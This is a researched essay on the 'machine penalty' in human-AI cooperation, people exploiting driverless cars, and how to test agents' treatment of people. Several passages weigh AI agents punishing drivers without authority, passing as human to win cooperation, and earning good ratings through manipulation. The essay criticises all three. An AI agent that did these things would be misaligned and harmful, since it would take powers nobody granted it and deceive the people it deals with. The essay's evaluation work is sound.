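The gap between 66% and 56% in Japan was not statistically significant, but people there may still sometimes exploit machines. Only second players whose partners had trusted them got to choose, so the groups were small and the test could have missed a moderate difference. There is stronger evidence that people in Japan exploited the AI less than Americans did (p = 0.008 with both games combined). Both datasets predate ChatGPT, and people may treat AI differently now that many use it every day.

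### How general the penalty is

Researchers call lower cooperation with machines the machine penalty. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a person that performed equally well. People were 0.65 standard deviations less generous and helpful to machines, a fairly large difference, and felt 0.38 standard deviations less moral concern for them. But in economic games where each side has to anticipate the other's choices, the difference was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. The literature search ended in February 2024, so the review covers little work with recent language models.

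In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, November 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some as AI, and players couldn't see their own labels. In mixed groups, those labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

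The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. A person who sends an agent to bargain may therefore get a worse deal simply because the other side sees an AI. The gap can't come from restraint by the agent, because the players labelled AI were ordinary people bargaining for themselves.

People can cooperate with humans and AI at similar rates but still exploit AI more often. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) reports that 402 people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated 52% of the time with humans and 49% with AI, not a significant difference. But when people defected, they expected their partner to cooperate in 29.5% of cases if the partner was human and 40.6% if it was an AI. So they knowingly took advantage of their partner in about 14% of all choices with humans and 21% with AI.

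Studies conflict on whether repeated meetings reduce the penalty. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes it as clearest when people play once and can't talk. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a Spanish laboratory, where participants treated people and artificial agents alike in single games but cooperated less with the agents in repeated ones. Perhaps some people need a few rounds to learn what they can get away with, as they did at Cooper and colleagues' bridge.

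In some groups, labeling a player as a human or an AI makes no detectable difference. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with a program presented as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of their 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token therefore returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who put it in.

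People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, whatever the label. The difference between the two labels was 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference as large as 5.

The players in this experiment saw only the group's total, so nobody could tell what the AI had contributed or treat it differently from the others. In Godazgar and colleagues' game, by contrast, every offer went to a labelled player. This suggests the penalty depends partly on whether people can single out the machine, as a pedestrian facing a driverless taxi usually can.

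### Pedestrians and driverless cars

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted that driverless cars would drive so cautiously that pedestrians could cross in front of them with impunity. Neighbourhoods might become better places to walk, but the cars would be slow in cities, and fewer people would want to use them.

The argument rests on the small chance that a car doesn't stop. Suppose someone would save 10 seconds by stepping out now, and would give up 10,000 seconds to avoid being hit. They should step out only if the chance of being hit is below

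10 / 10,000 = 0.1%.

A human driver may be looking at a phone, so the chance could easily be higher than that threshold. A car that always watches the road and always yields could bring the chance below it.

A car that always yields still needs room to stop. At 25 miles per hour, a car that responds in half a second and brakes hard, at 8 m/s², travels about 13 metres before stopping. In Santa Monica, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing in the middle of a block near a school, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Nothing suggests that the child was counting on the car to stop, but the collision shows that stepping out in front of such a car is risky.

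*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, from the opinion newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that people who exploit driverless taxis will reduce the taxis' profits and slow their spread. But the journalist in Ionescu's account could not rely on Waymos to stop even at a marked crosswalk. Both reports are anecdotal, and neither shows how often people take advantage of the cars.

Researchers could measure this by comparing the gaps people accept in front of driverless cars and ordinary cars at the same crossings and speeds. They could do the same for drivers who cut in. The speeds should match because a slower car gives everybody more time to cross, so people might step out in front of it more often without knowing or caring that it has no driver.

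The results would also depend on when the researchers collected the data. Millard-Ball's prediction assumes that the cars stay extremely cautious, but Waymo has since made its cars more assertive.

### What could discourage it

Cooper and colleagues' remedy, having the agent punish people, worked in the laboratory but would be hard to use in a city. The car would have to recognise a driver it had met before, perhaps from a shared database of number plates. Blocking a bridge for 18 seconds would also delay the car's passengers and everyone queuing behind the driver.

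Assertive behaviour, as in the Sequential Chicken model, can work at a first meeting, but only with people who have noticed the car.

An agent may not need to be very assertive, though. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people could talk with their partners before choosing whether to cooperate. The AI partners had selfish, cooperative or fair personas, and only the fair ones got people to cooperate about as much as they did with other people. If this carries over to the road, a car should do better by yielding only when it is the other driver's turn than by yielding every time.

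A company could also make its machines hard to recognise. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) discusses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which programs were better than people at getting others to cooperate, until the players learned that they were dealing with programs. A driverless taxi might likewise get more cooperation from people if it had no visible sensors.

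But the benefit comes from a false belief, so this remedy fails the disclosure test for exploitation. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, point out that letting machines pass as human conflicts with the transparency rules in many ethical codes for AI. It could also be dangerous on the road, because a police officer who wants to stop a car needs to know whether there is a driver inside who can respond to a shouted order.

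One advantage of legal sanctions is that the law already defines who has the right of way. A pedestrian who makes a Waymo stop at a marked crosswalk is within their rights, and only someone who takes the car's turn could be fined. But small offences are expensive to police, and enforcement can be unfair. According to flyingpenguin's *The Waymo Problem*, a blog post critical of the company, California cut back its enforcement of jaywalking rules in 2023 after data showed racial bias in police citations. The cars' own cameras could supply evidence, but every taxi would then also be collecting surveillance footage for the police.

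The remaining option is to accept the delay. If a pedestrian saves 10 seconds by stepping out and a car with one passenger loses 6, the two save 4 seconds overall. The passenger may reasonably think this delay is fair, since they are travelling in a heavy machine among people on foot. But if a bus with 40 passengers is behind the car, those passengers lose 240 seconds between them, far more than the pedestrian saves.

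Changing Lanes objects to accepting the delay because it expects cities with fewer driverless taxis to be less safe and more expensive to live in. Whether this happens depends on how large the delays become, and a newsletter's forecast is weak evidence about that. A city could start by accepting the delay and measuring it, since it can add fines later if the delay grows.

### Who may punish whom

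In Cooper and colleagues' game, the car decides that someone has broken a rule, chooses the penalty and carries it out. On public roads, those tasks belong to the police and the courts. The owner of a taxi fleet has no such authority over other drivers, who never agreed to the owner's rules.

An agent that judges people's intentions poorly will also punish many of the wrong people. Suppose 2% of drivers push in on purpose and the agent correctly identifies 90% of them. It also wrongly concludes that 3% of the other drivers did so on purpose, when they may have missed a sign or thought they arrived first. Out of 10,000 drivers, it punishes 180 who deserve it and 294 who don't, and the drivers it holds up for 18 seconds by mistake have no way to appeal.

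Companies should therefore be much freer to let their agents withdraw a favour than impose a loss. A car that sometimes lets people through out of turn can stop doing so for a driver who keeps pushing in. A shopping agent can stop buying from a seller who broke a promise. Neither needs special authority, because the driver had no claim to the favour and the seller had no claim to future business. Withdrawing a favour also does less harm than imposing a loss if the agent has misjudged someone.

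If regulators allowed agents to impose losses, they could limit θ, the least that a punished person may be left with. They would also have to decide what people may do in return. In an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, nearly 2,000 people played a shared-pot game over 20 rounds, some of them falsely believing that their partners were machines. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised contributions, but the machine penalty disappeared only when they could do both.

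Every player in those groups had the same powers, so people could also punish the supposed machines. A driver stuck behind a car blocking the bridge can only complain to the company or the regulator afterwards.

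## How to check an agent's behaviour toward people

A driver who can only complain afterwards depends on how well the developer tested the car beforehand. Tests range from simulations without people to records of millions of miles on public roads. The cheap tests are good at finding bad agents, but an agent that passes them may still treat people badly.

### Artificial partners

The easiest test is inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents trained from different random seeds and needs only a simulator and a few extra training runs. A low score shows that the agents rely on private conventions. A high score is necessary for working with people but not sufficient.

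The usual score also adds both sides' results together, so at the one-lane bridge, two agents that take turns get the same score as a pair in which one always goes first. The developer can see the difference only by recording each side's losses separately.

A harder test adds held-out partners, agents that the tested agent never met in training. Researchers usually create them by varying the random seed, the network design, the learning algorithm or the amount of training. Chirra and colleagues object that these partners can be varied and unfamiliar without resembling anyone the agent will meet in the real world. For example, people playing Overcooked stand still for much of the game, but a pool of 50 skilled agents may include none that do.

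### Bots trained on human games

The Hanabi bots that Dizdarević and colleagues built from roughly 148,000 human games are part of a public benchmark, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2). The benchmark has two bots for two-player games and two for three-player games. Researchers register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. The bots stay on the benchmark's own server, which makes it hard to tune an agent to them. Entrants may train on only 3,079 of the human games.

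Programs that only imitate people would have made poor test partners because they play badly in unfamiliar positions. In three-player games with their own copies, the two imitators scored zero in 66% and 76% of games. Further training by self-play, with a human anchor, cut this to less than 0.4%. It also made the two-player bots less accurate at predicting people's moves, by 3 and 8 percentage points, but their general style stayed close to that of people. When a hint was available, the bots gave one on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% in the human games.

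In an optional second part of the benchmark, agents predict moves from human games they haven't seen. The two parts give very different rankings. In two-player games, an agent that only imitated the released games predicted people better than any other entrant, but averaged 2.12 points out of 25 with the bots. The top scorer with the bots, an Off-Belief Learning agent trained without human data, averaged 21.04. A test of how well an agent predicts people therefore can't replace a test of how well it works with them.

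All the human games came from players who use the H-group conventions, so the bots represent one community of enthusiasts and not first-time players. Even within that community, the choice of bot affects the results. Chirra and colleagues tested an Off-Belief agent and programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without a description of the conventions. The agent and the programs did about equally well with the AH2AC2 bots, but the programs scored nearly three times as high as the agent with the Will-Hanabi bot.

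### Replayed traffic

Replaying recorded traffic in a test can reveal whether an agent hits people who behave exactly as they did in the recording. But the recorded cars can't brake for the agent, so the test can make it look worse than it is.

Replay can also favour an aggressive agent over a considerate one. If an agent stops for a recorded pedestrian who waited at the kerb, the pedestrian still doesn't cross, so giving way looks like wasted time. An agent that drove on aggressively would get a better result, because the recorded pedestrian can't be frightened. Replay therefore can't measure how an agent influences or exploits people.

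### People simulated by language models

Developers often test software agents with simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a customer. In τ-bench, a common test of this kind, the agent handles flight bookings and shop returns under a company's rules. A program then checks whether the final database is correct.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customers across all 165 tasks, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models used to simulate users made the agent look better than it was with people.

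The models playing customers were easier to deal with than people. People often left out details and sometimes lost their temper, while the models tended to give all the information at once and stay polite. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. This is a serious flaw in a test for agents that understand people badly, because the agent has little to work out when the customer explains everything.

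The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Better instructions may not close this gap. When Zhou and colleagues told one model about the differences they had found and asked it to behave accordingly, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score on a set of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

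Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) sorted 18 shop tasks by how often an agent had completed them in five runs with a simulated user. On tasks the agent had failed every time, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. Part of that gap may be chance, since an agent that completes a task one time in ten still has a 59% chance of failing it in all five runs. On tasks it had completed in three of the five runs, the simulated user made it look better than it was, because it succeeded only 39% of the time with people in the United States.

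The result also depends on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the agent's success rate over all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67% to 76%.

Testing an agent with several simulated users helps less than it seems to. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real chatbot users. They sorted conversations into 500 clusters by user behaviour and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them. On coding tasks, the closest simulated user differed from real users by 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no difference, while two sets of real users with similar tasks differed by only 0.03. The gap between real and simulated users was larger for writing tasks. Most of the simulated users also behaved like each other,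 so an agent that does well with ten of them may have been tested on only two or three kinds of person. Combining simulated users with different habits brought the mix closer to real users.

Some quality checks on simulated users don't measure how realistic those users are. *UserProxyBench* (2026), for instance, scores whether a simulated user keeps to its instructions, which is useful for finding broken tests.

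Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers use simulated users to compare many agents, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with real people and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Tests with real people

Another advantage of testing with people is that researchers can ask them what they thought of the agent. Their answers often differ from what the score would suggest.

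In an early experiment, 29 people each played three games of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and clearly preferred it. Three people scored 24 out of 25 with the Other-Play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the form allowed. Experienced players were especially negative about the Other-Play agent.

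*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a Hanabi study with 241 people, who rated some trained agents higher than rule-based ones. The game score was still only a weak guide to how people rated the teamwork.

Hanabi can't show how people react to selfish agents, because both players share one score. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used a mixed-motive game called Coins. Two players, each with their own colour, walk around a room picking up coins. In the standard version, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that other player loses 2 points. McKee and colleagues trained a selfish agent and one that also valued the other player's reward. They made a clumsy version of each by randomly replacing half of its moves.

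In three experiments with 501 people, participants rated the agents for competence and for warmth (roughly, how well-intentioned the agent seemed). These ratings predicted people's preferences better than their own scores did. In the last experiment, 301 people played one round and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. The ratings accounted for about 24% of the variation in their choices, and their scores for about 10%. People were more likely to stay with an agent that seemed warm, but its apparent competence made no significant difference.

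This kind of choice is a useful measure because it is harder for people to answer just to be polite when the next round depends on their answer. It also lets them refuse, which drivers at the bridge can't do.

Some players took advantage of the generous agents and regretted it. One wrote, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", and added that they felt kind of bad. McKee and colleagues note that this conflicts with the finding by Karpus's team that people readily exploit a cooperative AI. The comments are anecdotal, but they suggest that people's guilt may depend on how they perceive the agent.

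The agent with the best team score can be the least popular. In an experiment in *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), a person and an agent caught moving targets for a joint score. One of the five agents ignored what the person was doing and often took targets that the person was already chasing. When targets were scarce, it produced the highest team score, but people did worse with it than with any other agent and preferred it in only 20% of comparisons.

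Which agent people preferred depended on the gap between their score and the agent's and, when targets were scarce, on how many targets the agent had taken from them. Neither score had a clear effect on its own. A developer can measure the score gap and the number of targets taken without a questionnaire.

Customer-service tests have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues found that people disagreed with 71% of the failures τ-bench recorded, judging those conversations successful. People also judged a third of its recorded successes to be failures or only partly successful. One reason is that a pass-or-fail mark doesn't distinguish a failed task from a correct refusal to break the company's rules.

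Questionnaires would be more useful if different studies used the same ones. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers two, based on data from 409 people. One measures how cooperative a partner seems, and the other measures whether the pair feels like a team. But good ratings aren't enough to show that an agent treats people well, since it can also earn them through manipulation.

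### Evidence after release

Records from public roads cover far more encounters than any experiment, and they involve people who haven't agreed to take part in one. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Waymo compared its cars' crashes through the end of 2025 with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 83% fewer that set off airbags and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

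Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag make a fairer comparison than all crashes, because human drivers often don't report small bumps. But the figure for human drivers is still an estimate, and it should cover the same roads and times of day as Waymo's driving. If Waymo's cars avoided the most dangerous roads and the estimate didn't allow for this, the cars would look safer than they are.

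Understanding AI also reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, somebody hit one in another way. A moving Waymo hit somebody and could plausibly share the blame in only one case, when it struck the child in Santa Monica. The review relies on Waymo's own descriptions, but the pattern fits the company's statistics.

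Most of the mistakes Waymo's cars may have made involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so a count of only the collisions in which a Waymo was hit or hit something would have missed this crash. In Arizona, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while the car was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

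Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. A car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, even though a child could have been crossing. According to Claims Journal, the US inquiry into Waymo's school-bus violations covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations came after the software remedy. Those violations are compatible with a large fall in injuries. To find out whether the remedy worked, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it, and how many they passed illegally. The number of violations could rise just because the fleet drove more.

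### How a good average can hide a failure

Suppose a car behaves properly in 99.9% of ordinary encounters but in only 80% of encounters with a stopped school bus, and one encounter in 10,000 involves such a bus. Its overall rate is 99.898%. Completely fixing the bus problem would raise that rate by about 0.002 percentage points, so nobody would find the problem by watching the average.

An average can also hide poor results for one group of people. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded 45% of the time with participants in the United States, but the rate was 51% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The simulated user was also a worse guide to the agent's performance with the speakers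 of African American Vernacular English. Differences between young participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

Very rare harms take a lot of driving to measure. By the same calculation as at the bridge, it takes about 300 million miles without a single case to show with 95% confidence that a harm happens less than once in 100 million miles. Waymo drove almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, so it would need about 20 months at that rate. If the harm happened once, it would need about 474 million miles, or almost 32 months. Any software change during that period would weaken the evidence gathered before it.

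Checking a specific situation can be much quicker. About 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses without a violation would be enough to show that the car gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. If the fleet meets one stopped bus every 5,000 miles, and somebody decides to count these encounters, it could collect enough of them in about a month.

### A measure for each view

A single score can't show which of the five views an agent follows well, because each view can fail differently. The measures below combine ideas from these studies and the methods behind the views.

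| View | Main measure | What to report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate with anyone | Score with strangers, compared with what two human strangers achieve | Score gap within the team, and how often the agent takes over what the person was doing |
| Give way | Share of valid instructions and claims that the agent respects | Delay to everyone affected, and how long and where the agent stands still |
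| Keep a caution margin | How often people exceed the limits the agent assumes | Size of the margin, and how often the agent finds no way forward |
| Act assertively | Time saved for everyone involved | Hard braking by others, close calls, and how often the agent took someone else's turn |
| Take the advantage | The person's result compared with a stated fair baseline | The agent's gain, and how many people choose to deal with it again |

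For an agent that gives way, the developer needs both kinds of measure in that row, because an agent could respect every claim by never moving or avoid all delay by ignoring everybody. The report should also include the longest stops and what the agent was blocking, since average delay can hide a long stop. A rider in Miami reported that a Waymo had stopped across a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes. If a car made one stop that long and 99 stops of 2 seconds, the average would be 29 seconds.

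A caution margin is easier to check, because its assumptions are explicit. If a car assumes that the driver in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the developer can count how often drivers brake harder than that, whether or not a crash follows. The developer has to count this around the agent itself, since people may drive differently near it than they did in old recordings.

An evaluator can measure exploitation in the game Coins by comparing each player's score with a fair baseline. Suppose that each player would earn 20 points by taking only coins of their own colour. If the agent also takes 8 of the person's coins and the person doesn't retaliate, the agent ends with 28 points, 8 above the baseline. The person collects only 12 coins and loses 2 points for each coin the agent took, ending with −4, which is 24 below the baseline.

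If the agent does this only to the one player in ten who never retaliates, the average loss is a seemingly minor 2.4 points, but all of it falls on the most yielding people. Developers should therefore report each measure by type of person, including how readily people give way, whether they had noticed the agent, whether they were its principals or bystanders, and their age, disability and dialect. The report should give the number of people in each group, because a result from 22 people justifies collecting more data but doesn't support a firm conclusion.

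### What the tests do not yet cover

The people at greatest risk are the hardest to include in tests. Researchers can't ethically send young children or distracted pedestrians in front of a moving car, and most of the studies with human participants recruited adults who knew they were in an experiment. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were mostly English speakers in the United States, playing customers with invented problems, and they may have been more patient than someone who had really missed a flight.

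Tests of software agents mostly leave out bystanders. A simulated customer can complain if the agent makes a mistake, but someone who loses a booking because of what the agent did for that customer isn't part of the conversation. Neither a database check nor the customer's rating would record that person's loss.

The experiments are also short. In Coins, people played at most 12 one-minute games, which isn't long enough to show whether a town's pedestrians gradually learn to step out in front of driverless cars, or whether timid drivers get used to always waiting. The tests also don't show what happens when the same person deals with several companies' agents that behave differently.

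Records kept after release could answer some of these questions, but only if outsiders can read them. Understanding AI reports that Tesla removes almost all the important details from the crash reports it files with NHTSA, including the description of what happened. China's government doesn't publish crash data for driverless cars at all.
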